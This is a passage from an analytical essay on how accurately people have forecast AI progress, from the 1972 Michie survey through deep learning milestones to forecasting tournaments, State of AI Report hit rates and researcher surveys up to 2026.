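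The best evidence against constant overprediction is a 1972 poll in which 67 British and American computer scientists were asked when machines would reach adult human intelligence (AI Impacts, *Michie Survey*). *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* gives the 63 answers: none chose 5 years, one chose 10, 16 chose 20, 20 chose 50, and 26 chose more than 50. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that the median answer of 50 years was longer than in almost all later surveys, though someone who expected 35 years may have had to round up to 50. Those 50 years ended in 2022, so 37 of the 63 answers were too early and the other 26 may yet be right. The original database had only eleven other predictions from before 1980, and it had entered this survey as if it were one person's opinion, apparently twice.

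### Scoring a whole list of predictions

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* is a rare early case in which the total number of predictions is known, so a success rate can be calculated. Armstrong and colleagues split its predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and gave them in random order to nine volunteers, who accepted anything that had come true by 2011. The volunteers judged 42% of the statements true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and couldn't classify the rest. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned gave him 102 out of 108 (94%) and 127 out of 147 (86%). Armstrong and colleagues consider 42% impressive for such specific claims, but nobody scored another forecaster on the same statements.

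Most of Kurzweil's predictions extended trends in computer hardware. Armstrong and colleagues call that kind of progress "grind", meaning hard work that reliably pays off, and think people predict it fairly well. They contrast it with "insight", which is progress that depends on an unexpected idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859, and they asked how anyone could predict when it would be solved. One way is to use Gott's formula. The problem was 153 years old in 2012, so the formula gives a 10/163 chance, or about 6%, of a solution within the next ten years.

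### What carries over to later forecasters

In the early record, several founders of AI predicted dates that were decades too early. We can't conclude from this that AI forecasters in general do the same. The founders knew one another and shared the mistaken belief that existing methods would nearly suffice, so their errors provide little more evidence than one person's error would. The founders also rarely gave probabilities, so we can't calculate their calibration.

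Later forecasters leave much better evidence. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and checked whether the people who replied were unusual. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* publishes its forecasters' medians and revisions back to 2018. Later forecasters can also check their forecasts against measured trends, whereas Simon had a handful of programs and no trend to extend. Their dates could still be wrong. They get no feedback on human-level AI until it arrives, and anyone who expects today's methods to be enough is making the same kind of assumption that Newell, Shaw and Simon made in 1958.

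## Which advances in deep learning were foreseen

Researchers have made many forecasts about deep learning since 2012, and the target dates of most have passed. We can check these forecasts against six advances: deep networks for images (2012), Go (2016), the transformer (2017), gains from scale (2020), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and reasoning models (2024). A forecast counts only if somebody recorded it before the event. Checking only successes would make optimists look more accurate than they were, so we also need to check the ideas that experts wrongly expected to become dominant.

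### Images and Go

In 2007 Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun argued that tasks such as vision would need networks with many layers, but they gave no date. LeCun's convolutional networks, the design that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, were already recognizing handwritten digits in 1989.

Researchers were less clear about how to train such networks. Before 2012, many thought the key was unsupervised learning, in which a network finds structure in unlabelled examples. In a review for *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) credit it with reviving interest in the field, but add that training on labelled data had since overshadowed it. AlexNet, which almost halved the error rate in recognising objects, was trained on labelled photographs. There had been some warning in 2011, when a Swiss team's network outperformed people at recognising traffic signs in a contest.

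The forecasts about Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess, were more specific. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion in a match announced in January 2016. That March, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast for a program at the top human level |
|---|---|---|
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, chief engineer of Deep Blue | 2007 | Within 10 years, by brute-force search |
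| Hiroshi Yamashita | 2011 | 2015, by extending the trend in programs' strength |
| Rémi Coulom, author of the Go program Crazy Stone | 2014 | Maybe 10 years |
| Michael Bowling, who built a near-perfect poker program | 2015 | At most 5 years |
| David Levy, chess player and AI researcher | Before the match | About 2035 |

Hsu was right about the date but wrong about the method, because AlphaGo relied on neural networks to choose which moves to examine. Levy had the best earlier record of the five. HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play* recounts that in 1968 he bet £500 that no computer would beat him at chess within ten years, and won. Whether or not the win reflected skill, he forecast Go less well.

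According to Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, the few people who forecast progress in Go by extrapolating from data weren't far off, but nobody had made a rigorous effort to collect expert opinion. The popular claim that AlphaGo came ten years early appears in Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), which says experts had expected to wait at least another decade. Irpan (2016) argues that the result only seemed to come from nowhere. He points to Coulom's estimate in *Wired* as an actual quotation behind such claims, though Coulom had also told the magazine that he didn't like making predictions.

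By December 2014, researchers had published the main idea, which was to combine deep networks with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that judges a move by sampling many ways the game could continue. They expected the combination to lead to "considerably stronger programs" as chips improved, according to their paper, which is quoted in a forum post from that time, *Neural networks trained on expert Go games*. The same month, American Go E-Journal's *Scottish Neural Network Takes Computer Go to Next Level* (2014) reported a prediction by *MIT Technology Review*, based on similar work in Edinburgh, that computers would soon master Go.

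Coulom's estimate looks more reasonable given that a forecaster had to predict a rich company's interest in Go to get the date right. Small teams wrote most Go programs and ran them on modest computers. DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo, and the largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips. Brundage estimates that a version with 48 processors and one graphics chip would have been only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone.

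Even after AlphaGo beat the European champion, Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* reported that experts thought Lee Sedol might still win against it. The day before AlphaGo played Lee, Brundage extended DeepMind's curve relating computing power to playing strength and found that more computing time alone might bring the program up to Lee's level. AlphaGo won the match four games to one.

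### The transformer and the gains from scale

LeCun and colleagues ended their May 2015 review with a section on the future, in which they expected recurrent networks that read sentences to become much better once they learned to attend selectively to one part at a time. They were right about the importance of attention, but the transformer, introduced two years later, used it without recurrence.

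At the end of that year, RE•WORK's *deep learning experts discuss the next 5 years* (2015) collected forecasts from 13 people. Andrej Karpathy expected networks to become bigger and more complex assemblies of different parts. Networks did get bigger, but the transformer stacks many copies of one simple block. Ian Goodfellow expected neural networks to become the standard tool for language within five years, and they did. He also suggested using them to model proteins. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved protein shape prediction in 2020, just within the five years.

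RE•WORK's *deep learning predictions for 2017* (2017) appeared about five months before the transformer paper, and none of the six researchers in it described anything like the transformer. Durk Kingma of OpenAI did predict that progress over the next three years would still rely mainly on deep networks and the usual way of training them. Roland Memisevic expected networks to first learn how the world works from video and then get better at language as a result, but the large gains in language came from text.

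Many researchers foresaw that unlabelled data would become important. Seven of RE•WORK's 13 forecasters in 2015 mentioned unsupervised learning, and LeCun and colleagues expected it to become far more important in the long run. Pretraining on raw text is a form of unsupervised learning. But hardly anyone knew what form unsupervised learning would take. Clark (2016), in *Why AI development is going to get even faster. (Yes, really!)*, quotes Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, asking "How do you even think about unsupervised learning?" Sutskever suggested generative models, which learn to produce data like their examples. OpenAI had just hired Alec Radford, who was known for generating images. In 2018 Radford was the lead author of the paper on GPT-1, which applied generative modelling to text with a transformer.

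Researchers predicted the gains from scale more clearly. Sutskever told a conference in December 2014 that a very big network trained on a very big dataset was certain to succeed. Adam Coates of Baidu told RE•WORK at New Year 2017 that speech recognition kept improving with more data and computing power, and that new chips would allow bigger networks. Later that year Hestness and colleagues published curves showing regular improvement with scale, and Kaplan's scaling paper came out four months before GPT-3. By then researchers could have estimated GPT-3's loss, but not its abilities.

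### Chatbots and reasoning models

The method used to train ChatGPT was public well before its release. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human preferences to train simulated robots in 2017, and in early 2022 OpenAI described using the same approach to make GPT-3 follow instructions. In 2016, Brundage asked whether people should be surprised if Google soon announced a highly articulate personal assistant, trained on its huge datasets with deep reinforcement learning, and he found the question hard to answer.

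Most people did not foresee the effect ChatGPT would have. The State of AI Report, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes every autumn, ends with about ten predictions for the next year. The October 2022 edition came out weeks before ChatGPT. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists that edition's nine graded predictions. One was that a technology giant would invest over $1 billion in a company such as OpenAI, which Microsoft did in January 2023, but none was about a chatbot with a mass audience. Even OpenAI, which released ChatGPT as a research preview, was surprised by how popular it became.

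Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, came closer in an August 2021 essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which described each year in turn. For 2022 he imagined chatbots that were fun to talk to but erratic, and that intellectuals considered shallow. That is a fair description of ChatGPT's first months, although he didn't foresee how quickly such systems would gain hundreds of millions of users.

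Forecasts of reasoning models mostly described the need for them. LeCun and colleagues wrote in 2015 that major progress would ultimately come from combining learned representations with complex reasoning. They thought this would require new paradigms in which networks reasoned by operating on large vectors, whereas o1 writes out its reasoning in words. In his 2017 essay *The future of deep learning*, François Chollet expected deep learning to merge with program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that fits given examples. Language models now write programs, but o1 didn't come out of research on program synthesis.

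Noam Brown, who had built poker programs that beat professionals, made a better forecast in July 2023. Programs for poker and Go had become much stronger when given more time to compute before each move. He announced that he was joining OpenAI to look for a general version of this method and suggested that the gains could be enormous. Fourteen months later, OpenAI released o1, which Brown had worked on. The State of AI Report's October 2023 predictions included nothing similar.

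The following table scores the best forecasts for each advance.

| Advance | Content | Occurrence | Timing | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep networks for images, 2012 | Mostly | Yes | No | Direction, not size |
| Go, 2016 | Yes, from 2014 | Yes | Yes, by a few people | Yes, by a few people |
| Transformer, 2017 | Attention yes, dropping recurrence no | Yes | No | No |
| Gains from scale, 2020 | Yes | Yes | No | Loss yes, abilities no |
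| Chatbots, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Roughly, by Kokotajlo | Mostly underestimated |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | Partly | Yes | No | Partly, by Brown |

The occurrence column is not very informative, because most of those forecasts had no deadline and couldn't have failed. In four of the six cases, most of the idea was already in print, which is surprising because Popper's argument might lead us to expect content to be the worst column. People didn't know which of the many published ideas would work, or how well. Timing was the weakest. The clearest successes came in Go, where forecasters could extrapolate from programs' ratings.

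### People who were right early

Ilya Sutskever has one of the best forecasting records. In MIT Technology Review's *Ilya Sutskever, 29* (2015), he argued that people recognise objects in a fraction of a second even though neurons are slow, so the brain must need only a few steps, and a network with a modest number of layers could do the same. In April 2023, he expected deep learning to keep improving, with less of the progress coming from scaling (Stanford eCorner, *The Future of Deep Learning*, 2023). OpenAI's pretraining loss then hardly changed for almost three years, while its models kept improving in other ways.

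He has also been wrong. In 2015 he told RE•WORK to expect much deeper models, but GPT-3 had 96 layers, fewer than the 152 in the best image network of December 2015. He also expected models to need far fewer training examples. GPT-3 can learn a task from a few examples, but only after training on hundreds of billions of words. In December 2024 he told a conference that pretraining as we know it would end because the supply of text on the internet was no longer growing. He gave no date, but pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than at any earlier point in OpenAI's published record.

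Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote on his blog in 2009 that human-level AI was most likely to arrive in 2025, with an average estimate of 2028. At the time, before AlexNet, few researchers would discuss such dates. The prediction hasn't come true yet, though people often cite it as a remarkable success. His most likely year has passed, and 2028 is one of the two years Hassabis now gives. Legg was clearly right that the subject would soon be worth taking seriously.

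Gwern Branwen argued in a 2020 essay that simply making networks larger would keep producing new abilities, which was still a minority view at the time. He published the essay after GPT-3, so it predicted GPT-4 and its successors but not GPT-3. He was less accurate about how much attention would limit the length of a model's input. He described GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens (pieces of text) as one of its most frustrating limits, and thought it was infeasible to feed in entire books because the computation for attention grows with the square of the input's length. By 2024 Google had a model that accepted a million tokens, enough for several novels. This was partly because engineers found much more efficient ways to compute ordinary attention, as Gwern's own page mentions.

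Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is the most detailed of these forecasts and so the easiest to check. He expected developers to spend over $100 million on single training runs and to get more out of models by having them work through intermediate steps. He thought models would stop getting much bigger around 2024 while companies refined what they had, which fits the flat stretch in OpenAI's loss. His worst errors were about politics. He imagined that by 2026 AI-driven censorship and propaganda would have split the internet into separate ideological territories, which has happened much less than he described. He also thought AI would reach expert level at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. More recently his forecasts have been too early, and the AI Futures Project has postponed its date for fully automated coding.

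Some of these people were partly predicting their own work. Sutskever helped build AlexNet and co-wrote the December 2014 Go paper, and Legg's company built AlphaGo. They may have foreseen more than others, but they could also make their predictions come true. Gwern and Kokotajlo had much less influence over the results, so their successes are better evidence of forecasting skill.

Luck could also produce a few impressive records. Suppose 1,000 people have opinions about AI's future, and each has a 30% chance of guessing right about each of the six advances. The chance that a given person gets all six is $0.3^6$, or about 0.07%. The chance that at least one person does is

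$$1-(1-0.3^6)^{1000} \approx 52\%$$

and about 11 people would get five or more. We would hear about those 11. This calculation is too generous to luck in one way, since a person who writes a year-by-year story makes dozens of specific claims and can't get most of them right at 30% each. That helps Kokotajlo more than the others. But his claims aren't independent, because several follow from the single assumption that companies would keep scaling up transformers.

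Reviews of many people's forecasts show a worse record. *2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the predictions it evaluated for 2025 overestimated progress, though people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to publish short-term predictions.

### Expected successors that did not arrive

Geoffrey Hinton, who built AlexNet with his students, never liked that convolutional networks discard information about exactly where things are. In 2017 he and two colleagues published an alternative, the capsule network. Its units are arranged in small groups called capsules, each of which represents a part of an object along with its position and orientation. A capsule for an eye passes its output to the capsule for a face if their estimates of the face's position match.

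Because of Hinton's reputation, many people expected capsules to replace convolutional networks. Capsules did very well on handwritten digits. On a harder set of small colour photographs, their error rate was 10.6%, about the same as that of the first convolutional networks tried on it. The repeated checks for agreement between capsules were slow on graphics chips, and nobody made capsules competitive at large scale. As of 2026 they remain a minor research topic, and the transformer has become the new standard design for vision.

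*MIT Technology Review* put deep learning on its yearly list of ten breakthrough technologies in 2013 and neuromorphic chips on the 2014 list. The second choice turned out much worse than the first. Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain in hardware, using artificial neurons that stay idle until they receive a pulse, which can save a great deal of energy. IBM and Intel built several generations of these chips, and in 2024 Intel announced a research system with 1.15 billion artificial neurons. But developers still train all the leading models on graphics chips or on similar chips designed for large matrix multiplications. The standard methods for training networks work well on those chips but poorly with pulses, so neuromorphic chips would also need a new learning method.

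State-space models came closer to success. A state-space model carries forward a fixed-size summary of the preceding text, so it can handle long texts with as little computation as a recurrent network, but it can also process a whole text in parallel during training. Gwern's bibliography lists versions from 2021, and a version called Mamba attracted a lot of attention in December 2023, when some people presented it as the transformer's successor.

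*Debunking claims about subquadratic attention* argues that people have oversold Mamba and similar designs, including Kimi Linear, as solutions to the quadratic scaling of attention. Developers do use these designs as components. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models combine Mamba layers with some attention layers, and Kimi Linear has one layer of full attention for every three of linear attention. A forecaster in 2023 would have been right to expect state-space layers in serious models, but so far they have not replaced attention outright. A public wager on a similar question will be settled at the start of 2027.

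These three examples are arguably as selective as a list of successes, since they are famous for having disappointed people. The closing section of LeCun and colleagues' review is fairer because it is a complete list of forecasts from 2015. Their forecasts about unsupervised learning and language held up, and so did the one about attention, except that it expected recurrent networks. For vision, they expected systems that combined convolutional and recurrent networks and used reinforcement learning to decide where to look, but these never became standard. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 did learn to crop and enlarge parts of an image while reasoning about it, but o3 is a transformer.

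The same review describes two ways of giving a network a separate memory, neural Turing machines and memory networks. One system could read a 15-sentence version of *The Lord of the Rings* and answer a question about where Frodo was. Neither design is in general use now, and AI agents that need a lasting memory mostly write notes to ordinary files. Overall, LeCun and colleagues were good at identifying important problems but much worse at predicting which mechanisms would solve them.

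Some expected advances haven't come. At New Year 2017 Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, told RE•WORK to expect, within a few years, systems that learn continually from new data and experience. Nearly ten years later, most lists of what machine learning still lacks include continual learning.

On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that people would generally agree on the "next big thing" beyond deep learning no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. Brooks (2023), in *predictions scorecard 2023 january 01*, explains how he marks his predictions every year, with one colour for too pessimistic and another for too optimistic. This forecast is still pending. Large language models fit his dates well, but they are a kind of deep learning, so whether he was right depends on whether they count as "beyond" it.

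### The State of AI Report's predictions

The State of AI Report's yearly lists are useful because nobody can quietly drop the failures. By October 2026, State of AI Report (2026) had graded 69 predictions made since 2018 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Grouping the individual verdicts by topic gives these results:

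| Topic | Graded | Hits | Partial | Misses | Hit rate | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 18 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 56% | 64% |
| Industry, investment and hardware | 23 | 11 | 3 | 9 | 48% | 54% |
| Policy and geopolitics | 14 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 36% | 54% |
| Other | 14 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 50% | 57% |

Predictions about research had the highest hit rate, at 10 out of 18, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If every prediction had the same 48% chance of a hit, at least ten of those 18 would be hits about a third of the time.

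Nine of the 18 predictions in the research category are about methods, such as a design moving into a new area or a model growing in a particular way. By the report's count, six of these nine were hits, one was a partial hit and two were misses, a hit rate of 67%. The others include predictions about who would publish certain work or spend certain amounts.

Four of those six verdicts were generous. The first prediction was that small hybrid models would match the best image classifier with a tenth of its parameters. The model counted as a hit had about a fifth, and it scored 89.5% against the best classifier's 90.9%. The second was that transformers would replace recurrent networks in game-playing systems that surpass people, and it was judged a hit because two projects had made progress in this direction. The third was that somebody would produce a language model with 10 trillion parameters,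 but Microsoft had only demonstrated that its software could train models of that size. The fourth required ten times the training data of an earlier model, and GPT-4 reportedly had about nine times as much. If we count those four as partial hits, worth half credit each, the score for methods falls from 72% to 50%.

Two of the report's predictions were clearly correct. In 2018 it predicted that DeepMind would succeed at the video game StarCraft with reinforcement learning, and DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a leading professional 5–0 within months. In 2020 it predicted that attention-based networks would move from language to image recognition and become the best method there. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* (2026) considers this probably its most consequential correct prediction. Google's vision transformer paper appeared the same month as the prediction, so the work was already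 under way, but most people in computer vision still used convolutional networks.

Both were predictions that a known method would spread to a related problem. Goodfellow's forecast about language was of the same kind, and so was the report's 2024 prediction that an open model would overtake o1, which DeepSeek fulfilled within about three months. Predictions of this kind and short extensions of measured trends seem to have done best, and neither requires a new idea.

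In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) gives himself a Brier score of 0.22. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better and always saying 50% earns 0.25. His three forecasts of scores on Atari games, made by extending a graph, all came true. He did worse when he relied on enthusiastic experts or on a sense that a field was hot, as with speech recognition and with transfer learning, which reuses what a network learned on one task for another.

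Even the successful Atari predictions are less impressive than they seem. Two of the three were about the same number, so they weren't independent. The best median result, 434% of a professional game tester's score, came from a system that used far more computing power than earlier ones. Among systems with computing power similar to the earlier ones, the best result was about 223%, below the 300% he had predicted. As in Go, the trend held because someone was willing to pay for more computing power.

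Brundage's forecast about transfer learning may have been a near miss. He gave a 70% chance of impressive results in 2017, and graded the forecast false after consulting Sebastian Ruder, an expert on the subject. In the month he graded it, Ruder and Jeremy Howard published one of the first strong results from pretraining a language model and adapting it to other tasks, the approach that GPT-1 and its successors made standard. State of AI Report likewise attributes its own misses more to timing than to direction. For example, its 2023 prediction that a group would spend over $1 billion training one model within a year was too early.

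Its open predictions for 2027 include a testable one about continual learning, which is that an agent will halve its failure rate on unfamiliar tasks after a month of working for customers, without any upgrade to its model. The same list includes the prediction "AGI 2027," with no further detail.

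## How well calibrated forecasters have been on AI milestones

Most of the forecasts in the last section came without probabilities, so we can count their hits and misses but can't check whether events given a 20% chance happened about 20% of the time. To check that, we need forecasts that give probabilities for milestones, such as AI reaching a certain test score by a certain date.

A milestone forecast doesn't name any new idea, but it still depends on ideas nobody has had. The chance that some AI system passes a test by the deadline is

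$$P = k + (1-k)\,n$$

where $k$ is the chance that existing methods will be enough, and $n$ is the chance that, if they aren't, somebody finds a better method in time. A forecaster who thinks only about existing methods has set $n$ to zero, perhaps without noticing.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, set up a contest on Hypermind, a site where skilled forecasters compete for money. They predicted the best score any AI system would have achieved on each of four tests by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The two most important tests were MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level.

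| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The MATH score came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. Minerva wrote out many solutions to each problem, step by step, and chose the most common final answer. These techniques, chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting, became public in early 2022, after the forecasts were made, so the forecasters would have had to allow for methods they couldn't have read about.

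Google released Minerva on the day of the deadline. The record had been about 7% the day before, so the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic if the deadline had been one day earlier.

The prizes averaged only about $20 per person for each question, so the forecasters may not have tried very hard. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast, and 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

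Some forecasters did better in the next round. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), Steinhardt scored the predictions he had made in July 2022 for June 2023. The MATH record of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU record at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. Their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two published methods would already give 74.2%.

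Steinhardt had also listed the sources of improvement he expected on MATH. Most of them contributed, but he forgot that larger models would also train on more data. He could name most of the sources because the main techniques were public by then, though they hadn't been when the contest opened.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were a mix of superforecasters, who had proven records on general questions, and experts on particular risks. They made forecasts, argued about them in teams, and revised them. By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known.

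Four of those outcomes were about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to what happened. The penalties below are log scores calculated from those probabilities. A 50% forecast would score 0.69.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' penalty | Superforecasters' penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 1.54 | 2.38 |
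| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 1.39 | 2.63 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.83 | 1.60 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 2.45 | 3.77 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 1.55 | 2.60 |

The Olympiad result depended on reasoning models, which didn't exist in 2022. The superforecasters' trouble with MATH, however, came partly from misjudging what models could already do. In the first stage they gave only a 5% chance that the 2024 record would be above 55%, though Minerva had already reached 50% that summer. Steinhardt suggests they may have run out of time, and that some experts may have heard about Minerva sooner.

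Experts don't seem to be better forecasters than superforecasters in general, since the two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions. Experts were also more optimistic about climate technology, and there they were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. So the experts' better scores on AI might come from a general optimism about technology that happened to be right for AI.

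Both groups beat a sample of the educated public, whose average score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual participants did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy enough to move an average participant to roughly the 84th percentile, but there was no sign that the median beat the trend algorithm.

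### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace and her colleagues ran the largest surveys, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2016, 352 researchers estimated when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a high-school history essay.

Levermore (2023) checked their answers after six and a half years and found them fairly good. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible by then, and he counted ten. Their Brier score was 0.21, better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Multiplying every forecast's timeline by 1.5 worsened the score to about 0.27, and dividing it by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.29. The researchers also had some idea of which tasks would come first, since shuffling their dates among the tasks worsened the score to 0.31.

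The 2022 survey looks much worse. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that by 2023 AI had done eight of the 32 tasks so early that the researchers had given them less than a 10% chance of being done by then. If the researchers had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 should ever have come that early. Alexander also reports that nine tasks, including these eight, came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. That comparison is unfair, because every median was 2024 or later, so no task could have been late yet.

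AI had already done three of the nine tasks before the survey began, including playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker, which the researchers expected in 2027. They may have assumed the question meant something harder. ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey, could do five more, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

Alexander suspects that many researchers chose a number of years that sounded reasonable instead of working out a date. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical forecast date moved three years later, about half the six-year shift we'd expect if people always gave the same number of years. This habit did little harm in 2016, but by 2022 several of the tasks were only months away.

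Wording also had a large effect on the answers. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they didn't give the same chance for every *occupation* until 2116. Grace and colleagues also found that the 50% date for tasks was 17 years away when respondents were asked for a date and 34 years away when they were asked for probabilities by fixed dates. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. It's hard to call such forecasts calibrated or uncalibrated when the same person might give very different probabilities for the same event.

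The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one in the 2022 survey. Between 2016 and 2022, the date had moved by only one year. Researchers who had already allowed for something like ChatGPT shouldn't have needed to revise their forecasts so much when it was released. Neither date has arrived, so we can't say yet which forecast was closer.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Around the start of 2025, 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, predicted the best scores AI systems would reach on five tests by the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results.

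| Test | Starting score | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

This record is much better than the one from 2021 and 2022. These forecasters more likely succeeded because reasoning models had already arrived than because they expected fast progress. Developers mostly spent 2025 scaling up a method that the forecasters knew about, so $n$ in the formula above hardly mattered. The forecasters' median date for AI that beats people at every task was 2030, but people with later dates did about as well on the tests.

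The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In August and September 2025, it asked them how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and only one had been solved. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the experts' median forecast was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

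A year later, in September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*

Many of the panel's sceptics had cited missing ideas. Some wrote that AI would need "entirely new architectures", and others that it could apply known techniques but not produce deep new concepts. Optimists often cited Hassabis, who said in January 2025 that his company was within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems. A different company was the first to solve one, 20 months after he spoke.

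The forecast may still count as correct if the question requires the prize to be awarded. The organisers wait at least two years after a solution appears before awarding it, so the answer for 2027 will be no. Some panellists gave low probabilities for 2027 and 2030 because of this delay alone. If the question requires only a correct solution, the 10% forecast gets a penalty of 2.30. A similar question on Metaculus, with a median of 2035, requires the AI to work independently and the solution to be published in a peer-reviewed journal, so it could take years to settle (Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024)).

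The panel's AGI forecasts are even further from being settled. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median year of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, from a survey in April and May 2026. Both medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which each group considers 80% likely. Experts therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40% (half of 80%), and their overall median is closer to 2057.

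The same survey asked respondents to predict the longest software task that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts predicted 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. This exceeded the public's median forecast with more than seven months left. Because the record can only rise, checking before the end of 2026 can show that a forecast was too low, but not that it was too high.

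The gap between experts and superforecasters has changed since 2022. Superforecasters now expect models to complete eight-hour tasks at that level by 2028, while experts expect this by 2030 and the public by 2037.

### Which milestones come early and which come late

Forecasters' large underestimates were mostly about language, mathematics and other kinds of knowledge, including biology. Most of the biosecurity experts in one study thought AI wouldn't cross a dangerous threshold until 2030, but it had done so by early 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

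AI has tended to reach milestones in games and physical tasks later than forecast. In 2016 researchers gave a 90% chance that AI would beat the best *Angry Birds* players by 2022, and a 50% chance that it would fold laundry as well as people by about the same time. Neither had happened when Alexander checked in 2023.

Forecasters also often expect AI to affect the wider world sooner than it does. The 421 people who predicted 2025's test scores expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem by the end of that year, but only about 0.6% did. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because its abilities grow faster than their effects spread. Driverless cars, for example, have to clear regulations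 one city at a time.

Revenue forecasts have been a big exception. The same 421 people predicted that the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but many of them also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, when it grew nearly fivefold.

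Most of the adoption forecasts aren't due yet, so we can't use them to decide whether experts are too optimistic about adoption. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect AI to use 7% of American electricity and help with 18% of work hours in 2030 (Forecasting Research Institute). This is one reason it's too simple to say that AI passes tests earlier than experts forecast but is adopted later than they forecast.

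### Why ten questions can be little more than one

Suppose a forecaster considers ten hard tests that no AI can pass. They think there's a 20% chance that someone will find a powerful new method within two years. If so, AI will have a 90% chance of passing each test, and otherwise only 2.5%. The overall chance for each test is

$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.025 = 20\%$$

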